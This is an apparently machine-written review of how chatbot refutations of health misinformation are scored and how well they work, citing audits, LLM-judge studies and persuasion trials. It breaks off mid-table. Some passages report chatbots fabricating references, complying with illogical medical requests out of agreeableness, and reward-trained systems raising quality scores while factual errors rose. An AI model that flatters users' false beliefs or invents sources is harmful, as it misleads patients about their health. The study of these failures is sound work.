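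An authorship label can change how an AI judge rates a text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred text labelled as an expert's to text labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked text labelled as a language model's lowest. Letting the judge check things for itself doesn't fully solve this. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge inspected a database and confirmed that a program had correctly moved all 200 rows. After a false cue from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same fact but still failed the program.

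Citations can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions with an AI assistant that cited sources. Those who thought a citation supported the assistant's answer were more likely to accept it. This helped when the answer was right but made them less likely to reject it when it was wrong.

The older worry that LLM judges prefer longer answers has faded. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of their 21 models. But two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly favoured answers in a particular position, even though their verdicts were highly consistent across repeated runs. Getting the same verdict twice therefore doesn't show that it is right.

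### What text formulas leave out

MURSE, which Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tailoring Rumor Debunking to You*, writes Chinese refutations for particular kinds of reader, such as elderly women without a degree. One language model plays a reader who believes the rumour, another suggests improvements, and a third rewrites the text. After each round, the system calculates three scores:

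- **Tone** runs from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. Higher is better.
- **Informativeness** is how surprising a small language model finds the text. It equals −(1/n) × Σ log p(word), where n is the length of the text and p(word) is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the ones before it. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the published scores are positive.) Higher is better.
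- **Redundancy** is the overlap with the rumour, 2L ÷ (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two texts and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lower is better.

None of these depends on whether the text is true. Take the rumour "The flu shot gives you the flu", which has seven words, and two possible replies:

| Reply | Words | L | Redundancy |
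|---|---|---|---|
| No, the flu shot can't give you the flu. | 9 | 6 | 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 |
| Good news: one quick autumn jab brings joyful, lifelong protection from every winter bug! | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The cheerful reply is false and doesn't address the rumour, yet it gets a perfect redundancy score and would probably also score better than the true reply on tone and surprise. Low overlap is a poor target because a refutation should state the claim it rejects. Pang and colleagues wanted low overlap to avoid the familiarity backfire effect, which later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce.

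The problem appears in their own results, where the sentences that human annotators had chosen as the best evidence against each rumour came last on tone and redundancy. MURSE's texts scored best on both.

MURSE may still write accurate refutations, since the model that rewrites the text receives the evidence in every round. But the three scores wouldn't reveal an error the model introduced. The human test wouldn't either, because participants only chose which of two texts they found more appealing.

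An earlier system, MisinfoCorrect, had a similar gap. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023) trained a version of GPT-2 to answer tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, rewarding it for replies that were polite, rejected the claim, read fluently and stayed on topic. These were sensible goals. Of the 754 replies the researchers collected from Twitter users, 38% were rude and 76% gave no evidence. But a reply needed only some supporting words or sentences to be labelled as having evidence, so sentence 4 of the specimen, "Millions are vaccinated each year, so it cannot cause flu", would count.

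### Dividing the work

Each scorer suits a different job. An LLM judge is cheap enough to read every refutation, so it should go first and list suspected errors. Its instructions should include a warning about citations, and it shouldn't come from the same developer as any chatbot it judges.

Two experts should then read the replies independently, before they see the judge's list of suspected errors, which could steer them. If they can't read every reply, they should read those the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. GPT-5 missed 29% of the errors in Cecil and Freedman's study, and experts who read only flagged replies would not see errors in the others. Someone else should settle the disagreements and record the source that decided each one.

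Ordinary readers should report what they concluded from a reply, but they shouldn't be the ones to judge whether it is accurate. Formulas can check properties that don't require judgment, such as length.

### Scales or yes/no questions?

A scale from 1 to 5 lets a rater show how good a refutation is, but two raters can give it a 3 for unrelated reasons. Yes/no questions don't capture degrees of quality, but they show exactly what went wrong.

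Yes/no criteria may also be easier for LLM judges to apply. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for judging AI research reports in *ResearchRubrics*, then compared LLM judges with human raters. With yes/no marking, the judges' macro F1, an accuracy score that gives each possible answer equal weight, was 0.72 to 0.76. It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when the researchers added a middle option for partly meeting a criterion. Some of that fall is expected, because guessing scores about 0.5 with two options and about 0.33 with three, but the judges still did better with yes/no marking after allowing for this.

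If researchers do want a scale, a short one seems to work better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and language models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10.

A yes/no question can be as vague as a scale. To answer "Is this reply misleading?", raters must decide for themselves what counts as misleading, but anyone can check the answer to "Does the reply give the starting risk that the vaccine halves?" Precise questions may not remove most disagreement, since wording that called for a value judgement explained only about 1% of it in HealthBench. The stronger reason to use them is that the writer can see from a "no" what to fix.

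### Averages or gates?

Suppose a rubric gives marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, quality of sources and clarity. A false reply that gets 1, 5 and 5 averages 3.67, the same as a reply with only minor faults that gets 4, 4 and 3. If a reply must pass on accuracy to pass overall, the false reply fails whatever its other marks.

Giving accuracy more weight only partly solves this. Sharma and colleagues give mandatory criteria weights of 4 or 5 and optional ones weights of up to 3. A reply therefore loses more points for failing a mandatory criterion than an optional one, but in a weighted total it can still make up those points on other criteria.

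Here is the specimen reply scored both ways, with marks that a reasonable rater might give.

| Criterion | Mark out of 5 | Yes/no question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | Are the verdict and every factual statement correct? | No: side effects do exist (sentence 5) |
| Authority | 3 | Does each source address the disputed point? | No: the CDC is cited on general safety (sentence 3) |
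| Sound reasoning | 3 | Does each reason support the conclusion? | No: the number of people vaccinated proves nothing (sentence 4) |
| Non-misleading | 2 | Would a typical reader draw true conclusions? | Probably not (sentences 5 and 6) |

The marks average 3.0, which makes the specimen look mediocre but usable. It is also clear and polite, so a rubric that included clarity and tone would give it 5 for each and raise the average to 3.67, the same as the false reply above. With gates, the specimen fails on accuracy and the scoring stops.

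That result is right but not very informative. If the writer deletes sentence 5, the reply passes the accuracy gate and then fails on authority, so two drafts of quite different quality both count as failures. The gates should decide whether a reply is fit to publish, but raters should answer all the questions even when a reply fails a gate, so the writer can fix every problem at once.

Each strict gate also adds a chance of rejecting a good reply by mistake. If each of three gates wrongly stops 5% of good replies, and these errors are independent, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of good replies get through. An accuracy gate that fails a reply for any false statement also penalizes a slightly wrong date as harshly as a denial of side effects. It would be fairer to fail a reply automatically only if the error could change the verdict or lead to harm and a second person has confirmed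 it, and sentence 5 would still fail under that rule.

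## How do current chatbots score?

In published studies, between about half and nearly 90% of chatbots' health answers were acceptable. The studies tested different models, asked questions of varying difficulty and counted different things as errors, so their scores are not directly comparable. Few of them asked a chatbot to refute a claim, which is a different task from answering a question.

### The audit of five chatbots

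The most widely reported result comes from the *BMJ Open* audit that found false balance in some chatbots' answers. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots 50 questions in February 2025. Ten questions covered each of five subjects that attract misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards false claims or unsafe advice. Two experts on each subject rated the answers non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic.

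According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if a lay person who followed it without professional guidance might plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The experts used predefined criteria to decide between "somewhat" and "highly" problematic. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% altogether.

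An answer could be rated "problematic" in the audit without containing a false statement, because the researchers also scored completeness and paid particular attention to false balance. The headline of Eickhoff (2026), *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, equates "problematic" with "false". The audit's percentages combine accuracy with parts of the non-misleading criterion, so they can't be used to measure either one separately.

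The type of question made a large difference. The table shows how the experts rated the 125 answers to each type.

| Rating | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-problematic | 51 | 75 |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 |
| Highly problematic | 40 | 9 |

Only 7% of the answers to closed questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", were highly problematic. Answering these questions is closer to refutation because they are usually about a particular claim, and they often have one right answer. Open questions, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", usually call for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to go wrong. The supplements question is also worded as if some supplement were worth taking.

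The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, although Eickhoff reports that roughly a quarter of those answers were still problematic. They did worst on nutrition. The paper gives each subject a z-score, which measures how far its results were from what would be expected if the subject made no difference. Scores beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, while athletic performance scored +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. Stem cells, at +1.25, were not clearly worse than average. However, each subject had its own pair of experts, so a strict pair could have made the chatbots look worse on that subject than they were.

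Overall, the five chatbots did not differ significantly (p = 0.566). Grok had the highest share of problematic answers, at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were *highly* problematic, which is almost certainly a mistake. The five chatbots produced only 49 such answers between them, and if 29 had come from Grok, its z-score for that category would have been far more extreme than the 2.07 in the paper.

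### References, reading level and disclaimers

The researchers asked the chatbots for ten scientific references with each closed question. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to papers that did not exist. ScienceUpFirst, in a summary with the same title as the paper, misreports the 40% median as the chatbots giving accurate, error-free references "in only 40% of cases".

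The researchers measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which higher scores mean easier text:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

All five chatbots scored between 30 and 50, which counts as difficult and corresponds to the later years of an American university degree. The specimen reply uses short sentences and short words, so it scores about 82, which counts as easy.

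BMJ Group describes the answers as having few caveats or disclaimers. But eWeek's counts add up to 179 of 250 answers that recommended a doctor or other expert, ranging from 28 of ChatGPT's 50 to 44 of Gemini's. Both may be true, because a chatbot can recommend a doctor without expressing doubt about its answer. Meta AI gave the only two refusals, on anabolic steroids and on alternatives to chemotherapy. Tiller considered both refusals responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026).

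The audit tested ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, and developers have since replaced all five models. The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial questions may have exaggerated how common bad answers are. The audit is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for than of how often chatbots make them today.

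### Do newer models do better?

The tests of 2026 models used more ordinary questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots each gave 150 answers to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems.

| Share of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
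| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Even the best of the three chatbots made a major safety error in one answer out of 30. The differences between them were statistically significant, unlike the overall differences in Tiller's audit, so the choice of chatbot now seems to matter more.

Two smaller tests also favoured ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* assesses 11 answers from each chatbot about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.63 out of 3 for agreement with guidelines, while Gemini averaged 1.49. No answer directly contradicted the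 guidelines, but Gemini and Kimi, another low scorer, more often left out key information.

Easier questions, rather than better models, probably explain part of the improvement from the audit's 50% to the 88%. Older models also did better on ordinary questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of patients' requests for medical advice. The models tested included GPT-4o, and the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The definitions of "problematic" may differ.

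Chatbots still invent references. In the *Comparative Evaluation*'s own test, on the skin condition rosacea, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. In *OpenBioRQ*, by contrast, nearly all the references existed, perhaps because that test used agents that could look papers up. Researchers who report a fabrication rate should therefore also report whether the chatbot could search.

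### What nine experts thought of ChatGPT's vaccine answers

The vaccine study by Güvercin and colleagues comes closer to testing refutation, because its 20 questions reflect worries that lead people to delay or refuse vaccines. The researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o these questions on 4 August 2025, using a separate session for each and no account so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. Nine specialists in public health, paediatrics and infectious diseases independently scored the answers from 1 to 10.

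The table shows the average marks and two measures of agreement, for which 1 is perfect. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is high if the panel's average marks reliably separate better answers from worse ones. Gwet's AC2 is high if the experts gave similar marks.

| Criterion | Average mark | ICC | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 9.4 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Scientific accuracy | 8.9 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
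| Comprehensiveness | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Actionability (practical steps to take) | 8.1 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Correction of misinformation | 8.0 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Source attribution | 4.5 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Güvercin and colleagues explain the low ICCs by a ceiling effect. For example, more than 80% of the marks for understandability were 9 or 10, so the experts had little difference between answers to detect. This explanation is convincing for understandability and accuracy, where AC2 is much higher than the ICC, but less so for the correction of misinformation, where both are low. The experts had to judge whether each answer corrected any myths "if present", and they may have disagreed about whether a plain question contained one. They had no practice session to settle this.

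Source attribution was the weakest criterion by far, though the researchers entered only the questions and never asked ChatGPT for sources. The experts broadly agreed on which answers were better sourced, but not on what marks to give them. The ICC of 0.58 is for the average of nine raters' marks. For one expert it would be 0.582 ÷ (9 − 8 × 0.582), or about 0.13, and for the average of two, about 0.24. Many chatbot studies have only two or three raters, and informal tests, such as Gounder's of America.gov, may depend on one doctor's judgement.

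One of the lower-scoring answers was to the question "Can I get sick from the viruses or bacteria in a vaccine?", which is close to the claim in the specimen reply. It averaged 7.4 across all six criteria, while the best answers averaged 8.6 and the worst 7.2. The question is harder than it looks because the answer depends on whether the vaccine contains live germs.

Common vaccine myths seem to be among the easier subjects for chatbots. Güvercin and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4.0 and Gemini Advanced gave appropriate answers to 94.7% of 38 questions about myths identified by WHO. Another study they cite found only 47.7% full agreement for ChatGPT's advice on preventing rabies after exposure.

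### Other languages, topics and sources

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested verdicts without explanations. Seven models judged each claim three times, answering 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported, and the majority answer counted. The first set contained 1,975 nutrition and health claims that UK or EU regulators had authorised. GPT-4o-mini translated the claims for a test covering 21 languages. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for four of these languages.

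| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 97.3–98.2% |
| English | 96.2–97.3% |
| Korean | 91.2–92.9% |
| Persian | 87.8–89.8% |

The models scored about eight percentage points lower in Persian than in English. But every claim in this set was true, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The models wrongly rejected more true claims in Persian, but the test doesn't show whether they would also miss more false ones.

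The second set, 9,088 claims from Kotonya and Toni's PUBHEALTH collection, did include false claims. The models got about 28% to 44% of the whole set wrong. The original collection has 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones. If the test set had the same mix, a program that called every claim true would have been wrong about 37% of the time, less often than the weakest model, Phi-4.

The models did best on COVID-19 and worst on general health. They were also more accurate on claims from Fox News and the CDC's website than on abstracts from *Nature*'s site. Garg and Fetzer say these gaps are at least as large as those between languages. The scores measure the accuracy of the models' verdicts, not the reliability of the outlets. News claims tend to be short and name one source, while an abstract may put several cautious findings in one sentence. Models may also have learned to treat "The CDC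 says" as a sign of truth, which would help them only when the CDC was right.

All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier, and several are small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, because they cost too much to test on this scale.

The best language to ask in can depend on the chatbot. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* compares English and Arabic answers for people with diabetes who fast. Of 276 answers, 77% fully followed the relevant guideline and 11% contradicted it or were unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gemini averaged 1.74 for accuracy in English and 1.52 in Arabic, while ChatGPT averaged 1.54 in English and 1.72 in Arabic.

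### Fluent explanations of wrong verdicts

In *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a verdict and a short explanation, whereas Garg and Fetzer did not let their models explain their answers. They used 2,708 health claims from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese fact-checking site. ChatGPT-4, Ernie Bot and iFLYTEK Spark were each about 87% accurate, and ChatGPT-3.5 was 82% accurate.

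Those scores are less impressive than they look, because 75% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 75%. The researchers also penalized careful answers by counting "uncertain" and "partly true, partly false" as errors. Only 28 answers were of this kind, probably because the instructions asked for "true or false".

All four models accepted the claim that water used to wash rice can be used for beauty, which the fact-checkers had labelled false. Tan and colleagues note that the explanations were still highly fluent. The claim is vague, so the models' verdict is perhaps more forgivable than it seems, but a reader could not have told from the writing that experts disagreed.

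The researchers also measured how close each model's explanations were in meaning to the experts' explanations, using a program that converts texts into lists of numbers. The models' averages ranged only from 0.759 to 0.766. ChatGPT-3.5 and iFLYTEK Spark both averaged 0.759, even though ChatGPT-3.5 gave 481 wrong verdicts and iFLYTEK Spark gave 351, so this kind of similarity is a poor guide to whether a refutation is right.

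The models were most likely to misjudge claims about food controversies and about nutrition for mothers and babies. Tiller's raters also found nutrition the weakest subject, although they judged different chatbots in a different language, so the weakness is unlikely to be due only to one strict pair of raters.

### Questions that assume the claim is true

Most of these tests state the claim openly, but people often ask questions that assume it is true. The direct answer to "Can the flu shot give you the flu?" is no. If a user instead asks "How long does flu from the flu shot last?", the direct answer is "a day or two". That is roughly how long the side effects last, so the reply sounds helpful and accurate, but it confirms the user's false belief. To refute the claim, the chatbot has to reject the question's false assumption before answering the rest.

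UPHILL (2023), an early test of this, presented health claims at several levels of presupposition, from neutral questions to requests that treated the claim as settled. ChatGPT and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, agreed with claims more often when the request presupposed them more strongly, whether or not the claims were true. Both models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it changes only the wording of the request.

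Later tests have found related weaknesses. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, published in 2025, models initially complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests. The suggested cause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, is that chatbots are designed to be too helpful and agreeable. Eickhoff mentions another study in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on made-up medical terms that researchers had put in their prompts. *MedRedFlag* comes closest to everyday use, because patients wrote its questions.

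Tiller's audit included questions of this type, such as "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" They may help to explain why chatbots did so badly on open questions, but the audit can't be used to confirm this because its open and closed questions covered different topics. A clean test would ask both whether raw milk has health benefits that pasteurised milk lacks and how much to drink to get them.

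### From questions to posts

Refuting a social media post is harder than answering a question. Someone who asks whether 5G causes cancer has already identified the claim and wants an answer, but a post may only imply its claim, through a story about a neighbour or a screenshot of a study. The chatbot has to work out what the post implies, decide whether that is false, and explain it to readers who didn't ask for an answer.

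Tan's team and Garg and Fetzer gave models ready-made claims, and the other studies asked questions, so their scores mainly measure whether a model knows the facts. Fu and colleagues tested corrections that each answered a real post on X, so their results are a better guide to the full task.

Researchers could measure how the form of a claim affects a chatbot's answers by presenting each claim from a set of recent posts in three ways: as the original post, as a neutral question, and as a question that assumes the claim is true. A model that did well on the neutral questions but badly on the posts would probably have the facts but fail to recognise or address the claim. The set should also include some accurate posts.

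## Does meeting the criteria help correct beliefs?

Readers can still believe a false claim after reading a refutation that meets every criterion, and a refutation that fails the criteria can still partly correct their beliefs. For example, someone who trusts the CDC might read the specimen reply and stop believing that the flu shot gives people flu, but get a wrong idea about side effects.

The criteria describe the quality of a reply. Researchers have to measure separately whether the reply changes what readers believe, intend or do, and they have mostly done so by asking people the same questions before and after they talk with a chatbot. None of the trials below compared accurate replies with inaccurate ones, so they give only indirect evidence on how much quality matters.

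### Do conversations with chatbots change health beliefs?

In the Hong Kong trial *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, Zhang, Cheung and Cheng recruited 292 people aged 18 to 40 in the UK and US. Half had a three-round conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about a health misconception they held. The others spent three rounds discussing the ethics of AI in education with a language model, so the result is unlikely to be explained merely by chatting with a machine or answering the same questions twice.

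In the first group, agreement with the misconception fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%, both large effects of more than 0.9 standard deviations. But the trial's abstract doesn't give the starting level, so the 47% is hard to interpret, just as "halve your risk" is without the original risk. It could mean that firm believers became unsure, or that people who half believed the misconception stopped believing it. The abstract also doesn't report any follow-up.

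In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American students to use ChatGPT to evaluate information, including common myths, about flu vaccination, which is also the subject of the specimen. The students' misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a 7-point scale, a medium effect of 0.56 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, and the researchers report no follow-up measurement.

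The same students also discussed climate change, and their misconception score on that topic stayed at 2.20. If answering the questions twice were enough to lower scores, the climate score should have fallen too, although it had less room to fall. The students were not badly misinformed about flu at the start, so the study provides little evidence about people who firmly believe the myths.

Neither study shows whether a chatbot does better than an ordinary leaflet. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested this with 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. The parents either had children who had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or weren't sure whether their children had been.

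The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group got no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's material on the vaccine. The other two talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. It replied to one group in its usual style and to the other in short conversational messages. The researchers had told the model to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, from 0 to 100, and the average before the trial was 27.

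The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with the group that got no message.

| Group | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear difference |

The government material did at least as well as the chatbots at first, and only its effect was still detectable after 45 days. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey but never answered the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Those who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines, so the results may slightly overstate how well the chatbots worked, though the researchers adjusted for missing answers.

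In an earlier trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, GPT-4 Turbo did better than a CDC brochure. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and answered the questions in the same session.

A trial in China did find an effect on behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned the parents of girls in 180 school classes, by class, to either two weeks' access to a vaccine chatbot or the usual local health promotion. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings.

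Correcting false beliefs probably explains only a small part of the rise in vaccinations among parents who used the chatbot. Their score for recognising rumours rose only from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4, and the share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups. The chatbot seems mainly to have helped willing parents to act. Parents often asked it about eligibility, cost and booking, and 49% of those who used it consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the other parents. Vaccination rates are therefore poor evidence of whether a refutation corrects beliefs.

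### Does the evidence in a reply make the difference?

These trials tested whole conversations, whereas Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time to find out what makes the conversations work. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after GPT-4 argued against it. The study covered conspiracy theories in general, so the results may not carry over exactly to health claims.

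| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model tries to persuade, using evidence | 10.9 points |
| The model must inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The model must keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

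Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. The others may still differ somewhat, because each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points.

A second experiment is more relevant to refutations, which are often single replies, because it also tested a single message. When tailored to the participant's reasons, that message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Most people in each experiment still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who had leaned towards believing it, about one in six leaned towards disbelieving it after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and fewer than one in four did in the second.

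This is the best support in these studies for including evidence and reasons in a refutation. Replies that give no reasons, such as Malek and colleagues' thirteen standard texts, should do badly. But Costello and colleagues varied whether the model offered evidence, not whether the evidence was true, so an invented study might have worked equally well. Models can also persuade people of false beliefs, according to the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

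Correcting one belief may not protect people against the next false claim, according to the title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025).

### What readers prefer

Asking readers which reply they prefer is easier than measuring their beliefs, but the reply they prefer may not be the one that best corrects those beliefs. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) collected 1,498 articles by professional fact-checkers about COVID-19 claims. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write articles about the same claims, then used software to compare the wording. The models' articles expressed less certainty, used less evidence and, by two standard formulas, were harder to read.

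Then 99 American adults each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that a model had written some of them. About 62% of the 495 responses favoured the model's article for clarity, and the figures for completeness and persuasiveness were almost the same. Readers said the model's articles got to the point and sounded calm and professional, while some of the human-written ones seemed angry or went off topic.

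Expressing less certainty isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the claims may have deserved caution. The difference in certainty was small and wasn't clearly connected to which article readers chose. More worryingly, Zhou and colleagues suggest that citing reputable bodies made the models' articles seem professional to readers even when the citations were wrong or made up. X users may have made a similar mistake when they approved notes that the cited sources didn't support.

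The comparison is a limited test of models against professionals. The human articles in the pairs were all 250 to 350 words long, while the full set averaged 765, so readers did not see the fact-checkers' longer work. The models are also old. Nobody asked the readers what they believed after reading, so the study can't show which articles corrected more mistaken beliefs.

Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, compared AI-written and human refutations on credibility, emotion and logic, the three things Aristotle thought made a speaker persuasive. The AI-written ones did better on emotion and logic but worse on credibility, and all three helped to explain how persuasive the texts were. Credibility in this sense is an impression, unlike authority, and a chatbot could improve it by citing a professor who does not exist.

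### Does an "AI-written" label weaken a refutation?

Ji and Zhang also found that an "AI-written" label made texts seem less persuasive, even when people had written them, so the label itself must affect readers' judgments. The effect was weaker when the researchers drew readers' attention to the quality of the argument.

Experiments on beliefs give less reason to worry. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with a model reduced belief in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that people with little trust in AI changed their minds less than others, but their belief still fell about 11 points more than belief in the comparison groups. A label may lower readers' opinion of a text more than it reduces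 the text's effect on their beliefs, though a conversation gives the AI more chances to persuade them than a single text does.

A label prevents readers from assuming that a doctor wrote the refutation, though it doesn't show whether the refutation is correct. Preventing that assumption is reason enough to keep the label, even if it makes the refutation somewhat less persuasive.

### Fitting the reader or getting the facts right

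A reply that suits one reader may miss the point for another. Someone who once felt ill after a flu shot needs a different explanation from someone who distrusts drug companies. *Ask or Answer* describes RO-PnR (Reward-Optimized Probe-and-Respond), which trains a small model to decide whether to ask the user a question before refuting the claim. Questions can improve the final reply, but they also try the user's patience. The system is supposed to ask another one only if

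expected quality after asking − quality of answering now > c × n

where n is the number of questions so far and c is a small cost, set at 0.01 in the main test.

"Quality" is the average of three scores: whether the reply suits the user's knowledge and convictions, whether the user could follow its evidence, and whether it suggests suitable next steps. Accuracy is not part of the average. The researchers measured factual errors separately but did not reward the system for avoiding them.

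They tested three small models on three collections of false health claims. GPT-4o-mini simulated users who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they held the false belief. The table shows the share of replies with a factual error when the model answered at once and after RO-PnR training.

| Claims | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterHealth | 0.18 → 0.06 | 0.15 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
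| MisinfoCorrect | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| PUBHEALTH | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.14 |

Quality rose in all nine cases. On CounterHealth, Gemma's score rose from 0.63 to 0.72, but its error rate more than doubled. The researchers conclude that tailoring replies to users does not make them less reliable. This conclusion is fair for Llama, and for Qwen on two of the three collections, but Gemma made more errors on all three.

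The missing accuracy term may not be the whole explanation. RO-PnR first trains the model to imitate good example dialogues, then trains it further with the reward. On CounterHealth, Gemma's error rate had already reached 0.09 after the first stage, and the second stage did not raise it. On PUBHEALTH, the rise from 0.09 to 0.14 came only with the second stage.

After training, the three models had similar error rates on CounterHealth, from 0.06 to 0.09, possibly because they all learned from the same examples, including the errors in them. Those examples would have been better than what Llama and Qwen wrote before training, but worse than what Gemma wrote.

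Gemma could fit its replies to users without the training. When it asked a fixed number of questions before answering, it scored 0.71 for quality on CounterHealth and had an error rate of 0.02. RO-PnR raised quality by 0.01 and used fewer turns, but added seven errors per 100 replies. A developer who looked only at the quality score would have chosen RO-PnR, the worse system. Giving no reward to replies with a serious error would make that choice less likely.

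In a small test, participants preferred RO-PnR's replies to replies given after a fixed number of questions in about 80% of comparisons. The exception was a participant with low health literacy who firmly believed the false claim and preferred the other replies, partly because they relied less on official bodies. Such a reader might prefer sentence 2 of the specimen to sentence 3, which cites the CDC.

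### Plain words or exact ones

*Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) presents Controlled-Literacy, a system that writes refutations for people with low, medium or high health literacy. It looks for evidence at a matching reading level and then writes the reply. In training, half of the reward depends on whether the reply's Flesch Reading Ease score is in the target range for that literacy level (80 to 100 for low literacy). The other half is a rating from GPT-4o-mini, playing a reader at that level, so the reward again does not directly include accuracy.

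The table shows the share of replies that an LLM judge considered factually correct.

| Model | Low literacy | Medium | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
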